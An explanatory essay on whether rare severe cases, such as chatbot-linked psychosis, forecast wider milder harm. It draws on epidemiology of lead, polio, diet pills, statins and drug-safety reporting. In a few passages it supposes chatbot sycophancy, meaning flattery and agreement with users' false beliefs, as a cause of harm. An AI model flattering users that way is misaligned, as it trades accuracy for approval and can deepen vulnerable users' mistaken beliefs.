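# Rare severe cases as leading indicators of wider AI harm

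## How severe and milder harms can be related

In public health and product safety, a leading indicator is an early measurement that helps people forecast a later or larger problem. A few severe injuries can serve as one. When doctors notice a death or an unusual run of hospital admissions, and investigators trace the cases to the same drug, food or machine, the next question is how many other people the product has harmed less visibly. Artificial intelligence now raises the same question. Psychotic symptoms linked to chatbot use are often called "AI psychosis", which is a descriptive label, not a diagnosis. If some people are hospitalized with delusions after long conversations with a chatbot, many other users may be mildly affected in the same way, or the patients may be unusual and the other users perfectly well.

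A severe case is an individual harm serious enough for someone to notice and record on its own, such as a death or a hospital admission. A milder harm is a less serious harm of a related kind, such as sleeping worse for a month or growing surer of a mistaken idea, which may affect many people without anyone reporting it. Any count of cases needs a denominator, the number of people, conversations or miles among which the cases arose, because ten admissions among ten thousand users is a rate ten thousand times higher than ten among a hundred million. It also needs a background rate, which is how often the outcome would occur without the product, because some chatbot users would have become psychotic anyway. Prevalence is the share of people affected at a given time, and incidence is the rate of new cases over a period, so a harm that lasts for years can be common even when new cases are rare.

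The severity ratio is the number of milder harms for each severe one. If the ratio were known and stable, multiplying it by the number of severe cases would give a forecast of the milder ones. For a new product, nobody knows the ratio, and a useful one may not exist.

### Why severe cases surface first

Most early evidence about a product comes from spontaneous reports, which people choose to send in, and few people report mild harms to a regulator. Epidemiologists face the same bias at the start of an outbreak. According to *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks*, the patients who enter surveillance databases are typically those with the worst symptoms, so the proportion of deaths among detected cases is usually higher than among all cases. Suppose hospitals have seen 100 patients with a new infection, of whom 10 died, while another 900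 people recovered at home. The risk of death would appear to be 10% when it is actually 1%. Every proposed correction for this bias needs outside data on how reported cases differ from unreported ones.

One remedy, proposed in *Using secondary cases to characterize the severity*, is to start from known patients and follow their contacts, which can find cases even when people don't feel ill enough to see a doctor. Searching a defined population instead of waiting for reports is called active surveillance. Spontaneous reports are still useful because a pattern in them can be a signal, which suggests a possible causal link and justifies further study. But when no one else reports harm, investigators cannot tell from that alone whether milder harm is widespread or absent.

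Convincing evidence of milder harm can come long after severe cases are recognised. Doctors had recognised overt lead poisoning for centuries before convincing evidence appeared in 1979 that fairly low exposures reduce children's IQ (Wigle and Lanphear, 2005, *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures*).

### Shift, subgroup or separate causes

Lead exposure caused a whole-population shift, meaning a small change in the same direction for nearly everyone exposed, which also pushes more people past a severe threshold. When researchers measured the lead in children's shed milk teeth and compared verbal IQ scores, scores below 80 were three times as common in the high-lead group. Bellinger (2018), in *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors*, points out that the curves for the two groups never crossed, so children in the middle and at the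 top of the range also scored lower. Bellinger had earlier estimated that American children under five had lost nearly 23 million IQ points in total, with nearly half of the loss among children with very low blood lead, below 2.1 micrograms per decilitre. A clinic that counted only children with intellectual disability would have missed most of the damage. A chatbot could conceivably cause a similar shift through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, if the flattery made nearly every user slightly more certain of what they already believed.

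Severe cases can also come from a susceptible subgroup, a minority who react badly to something that leaves everyone else unaffected. Peanuts can kill people with an allergy, but those deaths do not mean that everyone else is having a faint version of the same reaction. In biology, the divide is seldom so clear. Wigle and Lanphear describe a Korean study of non-smoking women in which lower birth weights were associated with the combination of exposure to secondhand smoke and a lack of working copies of two genes that help the body break down toxins. For chatbots, the comparable group might be people with a history of psychosis or mania.

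A third possibility is that the severe and milder harms look alike but have separate causes. A man at the start of a manic episode may talk to a chatbot all night because mania has reduced his need for sleep. Another user may sleep badly because the same chatbot sends notifications late at night. Both would be recorded as "heavy use, poor sleep". An analyst could divide the number of severe cases by the number of milder ones to get a severity ratio, but it would be useless for forecasting because either number could change without the other.

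These relations can also occur together. A product might shift everyone slightly and affect a vulnerable few a great deal.

### Rose's argument from the average to the extremes

Much of the reason for taking a whole-population shift seriously comes from the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. He distinguished why a particular person falls ill from why one population has more of the illness than another, two questions that doctors tend to conflate. Rose observed that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, researchers comparing the sick with the healthy would conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only susceptibility would differ between them. Similarly, if every hospitalised chatbot user turned out to have had some earlier vulnerability, that would explain why those users fell ill and others did not, but it would not show that the others were unaffected.

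In *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990), Rose and Simon Day used standardised data on adults from 52 populations in 32 countries to correlate each population's average for a trait with its share of people above a fixed high value. The correlation (where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation) was strongest for alcohol intake, at 0.97, followed by body mass index (0.94), blood pressure (0.85) and sodium (0.78). Rose's explanation was that the spread of such traits stays roughly constant as the average shifts, so when ordinary drinkers drink more, for example, there are more heavy drinkers.

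The pattern extends to mental health, at least for common complaints. Anderson, Huppert and Rose (1993), in *Normality, deviance and minor psychiatric morbidity in the community*, divided a sample of 6,317 people into groups and found that a group's average symptom score closely tracked its share of members above the threshold for a probable disorder. Whittington (1996), re-interpreting the study under the same title, thought their deductions were flawed but their conclusion might be valid. *Changes in the prevalence of psychiatric disorder in a community* (Whittington and Huppert, 1996) provided better evidence by tracking change in a general population sample over seven years. A one-point fall in the average score went with a 6% fall in the prevalence of disorder.

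Rose concluded from this picture that a measure that brings much benefit to a population may offer little to each person who takes part, which is now known as the prevention paradox. Kelleher (2013), in *Prevention, Rescue, and Tiny Risks*, gives an example. If each of 300 million people has a 2-in-10-million chance of dying from some disease, halving that chance prevents 30 deaths, though no individual would notice the difference. Many writers use the same name for a related observation, that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. Rose illustrated this with Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had the lowest individual risk but had about half of the affected babies because there were so many of these mothers, while mothers of 40 and over had 13%.

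When a harm comes in degrees, most of the total burden can fall on people whose symptoms or problems are too mild to count as a case. *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention* cites Rose's estimate that as much as three-quarters of the social disability related to depression may arise in people who score too low to count as depressed. In gambling, the studies reviewed in *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?* found most of the harm in lower-risk groups, because those groups are larger, but found the gravest harms mostly among problem gamblers. *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* discusses how such results depend on the threshold for "harm", since a low enough threshold can place most of the harm among ordinary people.

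### Where the average and the extremes come apart

Rose reasoned from the average to the extremes. Forecasting wider harm from severe cases reverses that reasoning, and it also requires assuming that the severe cases belong to the same distribution as the rest of the population. Later evidence on this assumption is mixed.

Razak, Subramanian and colleagues (2018), in *Association between population mean and distribution of deviance in demographic surveys*, repeated Rose and Day's analysis on 524,380 women in 65 low- and middle-income countries. A country's average body mass index accounted for 98% of the variation in how many women were overweight, but only 38% of the variation in severe undernutrition. Average haemoglobin accounted for 30% of the variation in severe anaemia. Part of the gap may arise because a rare condition hardly changes the average, but the link was weaker at the low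 end of the distribution even for conditions of similar prevalence. Psychosis requiring hospital admission is far rarer than high blood pressure, so Rose and Day's strong correlations are an unreliable guide to it.

A high correlation between the average and the prevalence of extreme cases can also wrongly suggest that the whole distribution has shifted. *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve* (Penman and Johnson, 2006) examined Mississippi adults from 1990 to 2003. Average body mass index and the prevalence of obesity rose together, with a correlation of 0.93, but the curve had mainly stretched at its heavy end and changed little at its light end. Blood pressure fits Rose's account better. *Contributions of mean and shape of blood pressure distribution to worldwide trends* (NCD Risk Factor Collaboration) pooled 1,018 studies covering 88.6 million people and found that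 the prevalence of raised blood pressure changed mainly because the average changed, with a smaller contribution from the upper tail.

Psychological distress, the trait here closest to the chatbot question, has changed in both ways. *How is the distribution of psychological distress changing over time?* compares 24,707 Britons born in either 1958 or 1970. In their early thirties, 42.3% of the later cohort reported at least two symptoms, against 24.7% of the earlier one, and the whole distribution had moved towards more distress. Between the ages of 42 and 50, however, the share with no symptoms and the share with many both grew. *Divergent trajectories of psychological distress during the prolonged COVID-19 pandemic in Japan* reports that the median depression score fell early and stayed low while between 21% and 32% of respondents remained above the clinical cutoff, so the state of that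 group did not show how the typical person was doing.

### The same severe count from different causes

Suppose that scores for psychological disturbance among a million people follow a normal distribution, a symmetrical bell curve whose spread is measured in standard deviations. People who score more than 3 standard deviations above the original average count as severe cases, and those who score more than 1 above it count as at least mildly harmed. Initially, about 1,350 people are severe cases and about 158,700 are at least mildly harmed.

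Now let a product move everyone up by 0.1 standard deviations, a change that most people would not notice in themselves. For a threshold *c* and a shift *d*, the number of people who newly cross the line is

1,000,000 × [Φ(*c*) − Φ(*c* − *d*)]

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below *x*. With *c* = 3 and *d* = 0.1 the answer is 516. With *c* = 1 it is about 25,400. So roughly 49 people cross the milder line for each one who crosses the severe line. In relative terms the severe group grows faster, by 38% against 16%, which is part of what makes severe cases attractive as an early warning.

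A product could instead have no effect on most people but be dangerous to a susceptible subgroup of 1,032. If half of them became severely ill and the other half stayed well, that would also add 516 severe cases, but no milder ones. A hospital would see the same number of extra patients under either scenario.

Other changes could produce the same rise in severe cases. If the average stays the same but the curve widens by 3.4%, as it might if a product calmed some users and agitated others, there are again 516 more severe cases, with about 8,200 more people past the milder line. Distress also may not follow a bell curve. *Distribution of psychological distress is stable in recent decades* finds an exponential pattern in American survey scores, except at the low end. On an exponential curve, each equal step up the scale cuts the number of people by the same proportion, so a uniform shift raises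 the count past every line by the same percentage. If the number of people past each line starts out the same as before, 516 extra severe cases then imply about 60,600 extra people past the milder line.

| What the product does, per million people | Extra severe cases | Extra people past the milder line |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts everyone by 0.1 standard deviations (normal curve) | 516 | about 25,400 |
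| Widens the normal curve by 3.4%, same average | 516 | about 8,200 |
| Shifts everyone on an exponential curve | 516 | about 60,600 |
| Tips over half of a subgroup of 1,032 | 516 | none except the 516 themselves |

Nobody could choose between these rows by studying the number 516 more closely. More reports of the same kind would not help either, because we would expect them whichever row was true.

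### Evidence that could separate them

It would be useful to find a graded response to exposure, in which people who use the product more are worse off on average, including those far from needing hospital care. For lead, *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function* pooled seven studies that had followed 1,333 children from birth or infancy. After adjustment for other influences, IQ was 3.9 points lower at a blood lead of 10 micrograms per decilitre than at 2.4, a further 1.9 points lower at 20, and a further 1.1 lower at 30. IQ fell most steeply at the lowest levels, so extrapolating in a straight line from badly poisoned children would have understated the harm to the rest. Straight-line extrapolation did work for radon, a radioactive gas. Wigle and Lanphear report that the lung cancer risk measured in ordinary homes agreed with estimates extrapolated from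 miners, whose average doses were about ten times as high.

Chatbot use is harder to interpret than exposure to lead or radon because people choose their own dose. Someone who is already becoming unwell may talk to a chatbot for longer, which would produce a dose-response gradient with the causation reversed. Researchers would need to record use before symptoms appear. They would also need to look for the gradient among ordinary users, since it might appear only in a susceptible subgroup.

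Evidence of a shared cause would help distinguish related harms from those that merely look alike. If the same chatbot behaviour, such as agreeing with false beliefs, precedes both the hospital cases and the milder ones, changing that behaviour should reduce both. As in Rose's cigarette example, when nearly everyone in a group has the same exposure, comparing its members shows only who is susceptible. Researchers would learn more about the cause by comparing users of different products, or users of one product before and after it changes.

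The most direct evidence would come from measuring the milder outcomes in users and in a comparison group, with neither group selected because its members had complained. Random assignment to use or non-use would be best, because people would then not choose how much they use. By the usual conventions (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), about 1,570 people in each group would be enough to detect a shift of 0.1 standard deviations in the average score. Detecting the same shift through severe cases alone, as a rise from 1,350 to 1,866 per million, would take about 95,000 people in each group. If the harm were confined to the subgroup of 1,032 per million, a sample of 1,570 users would contain one or two susceptible people, and the averages would hardly differ. A precise finding of no difference would therefore count against a general shift of that size,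 but it would not rule out serious danger to a few people.

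## Polio, diet pills and statins: three medical warnings compared

Medical researchers have sometimes been able to check how much milder harm accompanied a few severe cases. Epidemiologists already knew roughly what share of polio infections were severe. Researchers had no such estimate for fenfluramine-phentermine, a popular combination of diet pills, but they found a good deal of milder damage when they looked for it. Statins, which lower cholesterol, can destroy muscle in rare cases, but they cause only a small part of the everyday muscle pain that patients blame on them.

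### One paralysed patient in New York

In June 2022 a young adult from Rockland County, New York, arrived at an emergency department with a fever, a stiff neck and weakness in both legs. The patient had never had a polio vaccine. In *Public Health Response to a Case of Paralytic Poliomyelitis*, Link-Gelles, Lutterloh and colleagues (2022) identified the cause as a type 2 poliovirus descended from the oral vaccine. This vaccine, which some countries still use, contains a weakened live virus. In rare cases the virus regains the ability to paralyse as it spreads among people with little immunity. Genetic changes in the patient's virus suggested that it had been spreading for up to a year. The patient had not been abroad during the likely period of infection, so other people in the United States must have been carrying it.

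Poliovirus paralyses a small share of the people it infects. Others have a mild fever, a sore throat or no symptoms. Among unvaccinated people, about one type 2 infection in 1,900 leads to paralysis. *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?* uses this figure, along with one in 200 for type 1 and one in 1,150 for type 3. A single paralysed patient therefore points to about 200 infections if the virus is type 1 and about 1,900 if it is type 2. A type 2 case implies a larger hidden outbreak because type 2 is less likely to paralyse each person it infects.

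These ratios apply only to people susceptible to paralysis. Three doses of the injected vaccine used in the United States prevent more than 99% of paralysis but do not stop the virus from infecting the gut, so vaccinated people can spread it without adding to the case count. The total number of carriers could therefore be well above any estimate based on these ratios. Rockland County also had many unprotected children. By August 2022, only 60.3% of children under two there had received three doses, compared with 92.7% nationally. In the zip code with the lowest coverage, the figure was 37.3%.

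Health officials could test the forecast quickly because laboratories still held sewage samples from COVID-19 monitoring. Some contained related virus from as early as 25 days before the patient fell ill. *Wastewater Testing and Detection of Poliovirus Type 2* (Ryerson, Lang and colleagues, 2022) extended the search to 1,076 samples from 48 sewer networks serving about 11.4 million people. Type 2 virus was found in 89 samples, 82 of them with a genetic link to the patient, and the pattern suggested sustained spread in at least five counties. New York declared a state of emergency on 9 September, which allowed midwives, pharmacists and some emergency medical staff to give the vaccine. Rockland's catch-up campaign, begun in July, had delivered too few doses to raise coverage much. Federal advisers had previously recommended the vaccine for adults only when there was a known risk of exposure,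 and they updated that guidance in *Use of Inactivated Polio Vaccine Among U.S. Adults* (2023).

The forecast of silent infection was right, but nobody could check how widespread it was, because sewage tests can detect the virus without showing how many people are shedding it.

### How many infections one case implies

Even with a well-studied ratio, one case is weak evidence about the number of infections. If *N* unvaccinated people catch a virus that paralyses one in 1,900, the expected number of paralysed patients is *m* = *N*/1,900. The actual number varies around *m* according to the Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often rare, independent events occur. A 95% interval for *N* leaves out the values that would make a single case too surprising. At the low end, the chance of seeing any case at all falls to 2.5% when

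1 − e^(−*m*) = 0.025, which gives *m* = 0.0253 and *N* ≈ 48

At the high end, the chance of seeing no more than one case falls to 2.5% when

e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) = 0.025, which gives *m* = 5.57 and *N* ≈ 10,600

So one case is compatible with roughly 50 to 10,600 infections, about a 220-fold range. The results below apply the same calculation to the other types, and to a surveillance system that misses half of all paralysed patients.

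| Virus | Infections per detected case | 95% interval from one case |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 200 | 5 to 1,100 |
| Type 3 | 1,150 | 29 to 6,400 |
| Type 2 | 1,900 | 48 to 10,600 |
| Type 2, half of cases missed | 3,800 | 96 to 21,200 |

Further cases narrow the range quickly. Ten paralysed patients with type 2 would imply about 9,100 to 34,900 infections.

An outbreak can also grow large before it paralyses anyone. *Has Wild Poliovirus Been Eliminated from Nigeria?* treats each infection as an independent chance of paralysis, so the probability that infection number *N* is the next to paralyse someone is *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N*−1). If *p* is one in 1,900, half of all outbreaks would paralyse someone within about 1,300 infections, but one in forty would pass 7,000 without doing so. New York may have had a small example in 2022, when, according to *Wastewater Surveillance for Poliovirus in Selected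 Jurisdictions, United States, 2022–2023*, a second type 2 virus reached the state separately and appeared in sewage but caused no known paralysis. Canadian researchers also found type 2 virus in sewage that August. As *Sporadic detection of vaccine-derived poliovirus type 2 using next-generation sequencing* explains, Canada's routine surveillance looks for sudden muscle weakness in children under 15 and cannot detect silent spread. It would also have missed an adult like the Rockland patient.

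The ratio is itself uncertain. *Estimating the Extent of Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus Infection* estimates that fresh vaccine virus paralyses between 0.36 and 1.92 people per million first doses. As the virus spreads, the risk of paralysis rises towards that of the wild virus, which the same paper takes to be about one in 1,000 infections for type 2. Nobody knows how fast it rises. At one in 1,000, the interval from a single case would be 25 to 5,600 infections. The ratio may also depend on age. *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* assumes, from past epidemics, that people aged five or over are twice as likely to become paralysed as younger children. One case in an adult community might therefore imply fewer infections than one case in a nursery.

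### Twenty-four women with damaged heart valves

In May 1996 a surgeon at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota repaired a leaking heart valve in a 41-year-old woman and noticed that it was glistening white. It looked like a valve damaged by ergotamine, a migraine drug, which she had never taken. Two months later another doctor learned that she had taken fenfluramine and phentermine for 25 months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved these appetite suppressants separately, but never in combination. In January 1997 a doctor in Fargo, North Dakota, asked the clinic whether diet drugs could affect heart valves. Technicians in Fargo had found 12 patients with unusual valves, and all 12 had taken the combination.

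*Valvular Heart Disease Associated with Fenfluramine–Phentermine* (Connolly, Crary and colleagues, 1997) described 24 women with an average age of 44 and no history of heart disease. All had leaking valves, and five had already needed surgery. Eight also had newly discovered high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Under the microscope, the plaques on their valves were identical to those seen after ergotamine use and in patients with carcinoid disease, whose tumours release large amounts of serotonin into the blood. Fenfluramine also releases serotonin, which is a plausible mechanism for the valve damage.

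No one could calculate a rate from these cases, because doctors had come across the women during ordinary care, mostly at two medical centres, and had not searched records for others. Americans filled more than 18 million prescriptions for the two drugs in 1996 alone.

After the cases became public in July 1997, the FDA wrote to 700,000 health-care practitioners and institutions to ask for more. *Cardiac Valvulopathy Associated with Exposure to Fenfluramine or Dexfenfluramine* (1997), a bulletin from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), counted 113 confirmed reports by the end of September. Surgeons had replaced valves in 27 of these patients, three of whom died afterwards. These reports added more individual cases, but five surveys suggested that leaking valves were common even among users with no obvious heart disease or symptoms. Doctors scanned the hearts of 284 such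 users with ultrasound (an echocardiogram). In 32.8% of them, at least one valve leaked enough to meet the FDA's definition, which was at least a mild leak at the aortic valve or at least a moderate leak at the mitral valve. The expected figure for the general population was 5% or less.

The five clinics used different methods but got similar results, from 30.0% to 38.3%. Only 17% of the people with these leaks had a heart murmur that a doctor could hear with a stethoscope. On 15 September, about ten weeks after the first cases became public, the FDA and the manufacturers announced the withdrawal of fenfluramine and its close relative dexfenfluramine.

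### Why the first surveys overstated the harm

None of the five surveys had a comparison group. Later researchers scanned both users and similar people who had not taken the drugs, without telling those reading the scans who was in which group. *Valvular abnormalities and cardiovascular status following exposure to dexfenfluramine or phentermine/fenfluramine* (2000) covered 1,473 people at 25 centres. It found aortic leaks that met the FDA definition in 13.7% of those who had taken the combination, 8.9% of those who had taken dexfenfluramine and 4.1% of those who had taken neither. *Effect of fenfluramine-derivative diet pills on cardiac valves* (2002) pooled the available studies and found leaks at either valve in 12.0% of people who had used the drugs for more than 90 days, compared with 5.9% of non-users. Leaks were not clearly more common after shorter use.

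Long-term users therefore had about 6 extra leaks per 100 people. The first surveys, which assumed a background rate of 5%, had suggested nearly 28 extra leaks per 100.

Loke, Derry and Pritchard-Copley (2002), in *Appetite suppressants and valvular heart disease*, offer several reasons for the gap. People who knew that a patient had taken the pills may have looked harder for leaks, set the machine to make them more visible, or chosen the worse of two grades for a borderline leak. For example, one research team found leaks in more than 30% of its first 67 participants, but the rate fell to 19% after the team hid patients' drug histories from the main person reading the scans. Patients in the uncontrolled studies were also unlikely to be typical users, since some had been referred to heart clinics. They had taken the drugs for longer, an average of 310 days against 266 in the controlled studies.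 Some leaks had also had time to heal before the later studies began, though Loke and colleagues thought healing was too slow to explain most of the difference.

Blinding did not always lower the rate of valve leaks found. In *Valvular regurgitation and surgery associated with fenfluramine use*, Dahl, Allen and colleagues (2008) examined 5,743 users at one Utah clinic, where for about 15 months the cardiologists read scans without knowing who had taken the drugs. The cardiologists found aortic leaks in 19.4% of patients during that period and 14.4% at other times. Patient selection and length of use probably explain at least part of what Loke and colleagues attribute to scan readers being eager to find leaks.

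The controlled studies may also have made the drugs look too safe. Leaks in untreated people accumulate over many years, whereas those caused by the pills appeared within months. Hopkins and Polukoff (2003) therefore compared the rates at which new leaks developed, and estimated that the drugs multiplied the incidence of aortic leaks by almost 20, although prevalence had only about doubled. These results can both be true, because a drug may cause leaks at many times the normal rate for a year and still leave most of its users with healthy valves. The excess in prevalence is more useful for forecasting how many users have been harmed.

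Most of the extra damage was mild, and some of it went away. In Utah, 400 patients whose leaks met the FDA definition were scanned again later, and 131 no longer met it. Loke and colleagues pooled the controlled studies and found severe aortic leaks in 0.23% of users and 0.22% of non-users. The controlled studies established the milder harm but were too small to detect the severe harm that had prompted them.

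### Statins and muscle pain

It is well established that statins can damage muscle, which is called myopathy, and that in the worst form, rhabdomyolysis, the muscle breaks down. According to *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022), statins cause about one extra case of myopathy per 10,000 person-years (one person-year is one person taking the drug for one year). They cause two or three cases of rhabdomyolysis per 100,000 person-years. The risk varies with the drug and the dose. The manufacturer of cerivastatin withdrew it because of muscle breakdown. In one trial, an 80 mg dose of simvastatin, which regulators no longer approve, produced about six times as much myopathy as a 20 mg dose.

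*Statin intolerance and statin-associated muscular pain* also reports that up to a third of statin patients in registries and everyday practice complain of muscle pain. *Statin-related Muscle Toxicity* grades the drugs' muscle effects on a scale. The lowest grade, found in 1.5% to 26% of users, involves no muscle symptoms, and the highest affects two users in a million each year. The scale could be read as one process at different strengths, with ordinary muscle pain in the middle and rhabdomyolysis as the visible part of widespread muscle damage.

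Reith and colleagues tested that interpretation using the individual records of 123,940 people in 19 trials that randomly assigned participants to a statin or a placebo. Neither the participants nor their doctors knew who was taking the statin. Over a median of 4.3 years, 27.1% of the statin group reported muscle pain or weakness, compared with 26.6% of the placebo group.

The small difference was real, and it came early. During the first year, people on statins reported muscle symptoms 7% more often than people on placebo, an excess of 11 reports per 1,000 person-years (with a 95% interval of 6 to 16). After that there was no overall excess, though a small one may have persisted at high doses. From the 7% it follows that the statin was responsible for about one in 15 of the first-year reports in the statin group:

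(1.07 − 1.00) / 1.07 ≈ 0.065

The other 14 people would have had their pain anyway. Myopathy, by contrast, was about three times as common on statins as on placebo in the first year, so the drug had caused roughly two-thirds of the cases among people taking it. A doctor who blamed the statin would therefore usually have been right about myopathy but wrong about an aching shoulder.

This makes a severity ratio calculated only from patients on the drug unreliable. By the end of the trials, 27.1% of the statin group had reported muscle symptoms and 0.08% had developed myopathy, or about 340 people with milder complaints for each severe case. Subtracting the placebo group's rates lowers the ratio to about 12. The second figure is approximate because the published percentages are rounded, but rounding could not explain such a large difference.

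The forecast of milder harm got the size of the effect wrong more than its direction. If a million people start a statin, an excess of 11 per 1,000 means that about 11,000 more people will have muscle pain or weakness in the first year, compared with about 100 cases of myopathy. High doses may cause more muscle pain. *Statin intolerance and statin-associated muscular pain* describes a six-month trial of high-dose atorvastatin in which 9.4% of people on the drug had muscle pain, against 4.6% on placebo, although tests found no sign of muscle damage. Reith and colleagues judged that most of the muscle pain statins cause is mild, and a small harm compared with the heart attacks and strokes the drugs prevent.

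### Symptoms caused by expectation

Many people feel worse on statins and better when they stop, even if the drug itself causes little of the pain. Part of the reason is the nocebo effect, in which people develop symptoms because they expect a treatment to cause them.

Howard, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Side Effect Patterns in a Crossover Trial* (SAMSON), studied 60 people who had given up statins because of intolerable symptoms that began within two weeks of starting. Each participant received twelve bottles, one for each month, in random order. Four contained atorvastatin, four identical placebo tablets, and four were empty. Participants scored their symptoms from 0 to 100 every day on a phone app. The average was 8.0 in months without tablets, 15.4 on placebo and 16.3 on the statin.

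The empty bottles matter because they separate the effect of taking a tablet from aches that would have been there anyway. Howard and colleagues divided the rise in symptoms on placebo by the rise on the statin:

(15.4 − 8.0) / (16.3 − 8.0) ≈ 0.9

About 90% of the extra symptoms that SAMSON participants had on statins also appeared when they took a placebo. The tablets did make them feel ill, and they stopped early because of intolerable symptoms in 17% of placebo months, compared with 22% of statin months. Their symptom scores often fell by more than half within three days of stopping either tablet. Doctors commonly take recovery after stopping a drug as evidence that the drug caused the symptoms, but in SAMSON recovery could not distinguish the statin from the placebo. Six months after the trial, half of the participants were taking statins again.

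A larger trial, StatinWISE, also compared statin and placebo periods within the same patients. *Statin treatment and muscle symptoms* reports average muscle symptom scores of 1.68 out of 10 on the statin and 1.85 on placebo. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.36 points in the statin's favour to 0.14 points against it, so any average harm in that group was slight.

Averages like these could still hide a few people who react to the drug itself. SAMSON excluded anyone with a history of dangerous side effects such as rhabdomyolysis. The original plan was to calculate a separate ratio for each participant, but many of the ratios were too unstable to use. Eight people stopped early only in statin months and five only in placebo months, so chance could explain most of the difference. Although the trial is good evidence about the typical person who gives up statins, it is weak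 evidence about a small susceptible subgroup.

### What separates the three

Epidemiologists could estimate the size of the New York outbreak because earlier epidemics had given them a ratio of infections to severe cases, and because a national system collects reports of sudden, unexplained limb weakness. Such a ratio is of little use without a nearly complete count of severe cases. For the diet pills, the Utah study later made a rough ratio possible. Of its 5,743 users, 18.4% had valve leaks that met the FDA definition, and 25 had valve surgery that the doctors attributed to the drug. Subtracting a background rate of 5.9% gives about 29 extra leaks for each operation. If the FDA had known this ratio in September 1997 and applied it to the 27 valve replacements in its files, it would have forecast fewer than 800 people with leaks. Loke and colleagues' pooled excess of 4.9% for aortic leaks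 implies almost 60,000, even on CDC's lowest estimate of 1.2 million users. The FDA's forecast would have been too low because most of the operations had either gone unreported or not yet happened.

Evidence of a shared mechanism helped to make up for the missing ratio. The severe and milder valve cases looked alike on scans, and leaks were more common with longer use. *Benfluorex and Unexplained Valvular Heart Disease* reports that doctors then found valve disease in three patients taking pergolide, which also acts on the serotonin system, and that later studies confirmed the link. Researchers traced the damage to one serotonin receptor, 5-HT2B, and warned doctors about other drugs that strongly activate it. Benfluorex, a relative of fenfluramine, was also tested in a randomised trial. *Echocardiographic Evidence for Valvular Toxicity of Benfluorex* reports that 82 patients on the drug developed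 new or worse leaks, compared with 33 on a different diabetes drug. Nearly all the leaks were slight, and none caused symptoms.

With statins, the mild and severe complaints both involved muscle but mostly had different causes. Damaged muscle releases the enzyme creatine kinase into the blood. Among trial participants who reported muscle symptoms and were tested at about the same time, 96.7% had levels below three times the upper limit of normal. Fewer than 7% of the reports came with a test, so this is suggestive at best, but it fits the finding that the statin and placebo groups reported muscle symptoms at nearly the same rate.

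Muscle pain is also far more common than leaking valves among people who take neither drug, so a comparison group matters more for statins. The diet-pill surveys had no comparison group, and although the milder harm they reported was real, their estimates of its size were off by a factor of four or five. The same approach to statins would have attributed to the drug about 15 times as many first-year complaints as it caused. The number of complaints also depended on how researchers asked. The share of participants reporting muscle symptoms in the first year ranged from 1.0% in one trial to 60.5% in another, though the relative difference between statin and placebo did not clearly vary with that share. Many of the milder harms that people attribute to chatbots, such as poor sleep or growing certainty about a mistaken idea, are more like muscle pain than like a plaque on a heart valve, because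 many people have them without using chatbots.

A comparison group helps only if investigators measure the right outcome. Loke and colleagues found 57 randomised trials of the diet pills, with 2,907 people on the drugs and 2,252 controls. Across these trials, investigators recorded one case of valve disease, which they attributed to a heart attack. They did not routinely scan participants' hearts in any of the trials.

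## Drug-safety reports: how a signal is found, and how Vioxx's was missed

The damaged valves in the diet-pill patients were found because a surgeon and some technicians noticed something odd and wondered whether a drug had caused it. Regulators around the world depend on suspicions like theirs. Relying on them works best for harms that look unusual. It failed with rofecoxib (Vioxx), a painkiller that caused heart attacks, because a heart attack in an older person with arthritis looks ordinary.

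### From a suspicion to a warning label

International drug-safety reporting grew out of the thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s, when a sedative caused severe birth defects in many countries. In 1968 the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a programme for countries to share reports of individual cases, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a draft report from CIOMS, an international council of medical organisations.

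A doctor, pharmacist, patient or relative who suspects that a drug caused a reaction can send a spontaneous report to the manufacturer, a professional commission or a regulator (*Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*). A Swiss report must include at least a patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a reaction (Weber, Bartel and colleagues, 2026, *Increasing the reporting of adverse drug reaction‐related hospitalizations*). Staff code the reaction in a standard medical vocabulary and add the report to a database that may hold millions of others. Software then looks for drugs and events that appear together more often than they would if they were unrelated.

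An alert from the software is only a statistical pattern, so assessors read the individual reports, look for other explanations, and check trials and other studies. They may then drop the matter, ask for more research, add a warning to the label, or take the drug off the market.

The databases are a poor guide to how common different harms are. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports paves the way for de-risking* (Maciejewski, Lounkine and colleagues, 2017) analysed more than 8.7 million reports to the FDA. Health professionals had sent about half of them, patients more than a third and lawyers 3%. Almost 15% of the cases ended in death, and only about 40% of the outcomes were relatively benign, because people tend to report the harms they consider serious. A severity ratio calculated from these counts would therefore overstate the share of harmed patients who die. About 5% of reports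 also listed the illness the drug treats as one of its side effects, such as diabetes for a diabetes drug.

### Comparing reports with other reports

Nobody knows how many cases go unreported, so analysts compare reports about one product with reports about others. Suppose a particular event appears in 20 of a database's 1,000 reports about one product and in 100 of its 50,000 reports about all other products.

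| | Reports of the event | Reports of other events | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| This product | *a* = 20 | *b* = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other products | *c* = 100 | *d* = 49,900 | 50,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the event's share of reports in the two rows:

[*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = 0.02 / 0.002 = 10

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds instead:

*ad*/*bc* = (20 × 49,900) / (980 × 100) ≈ 10.2

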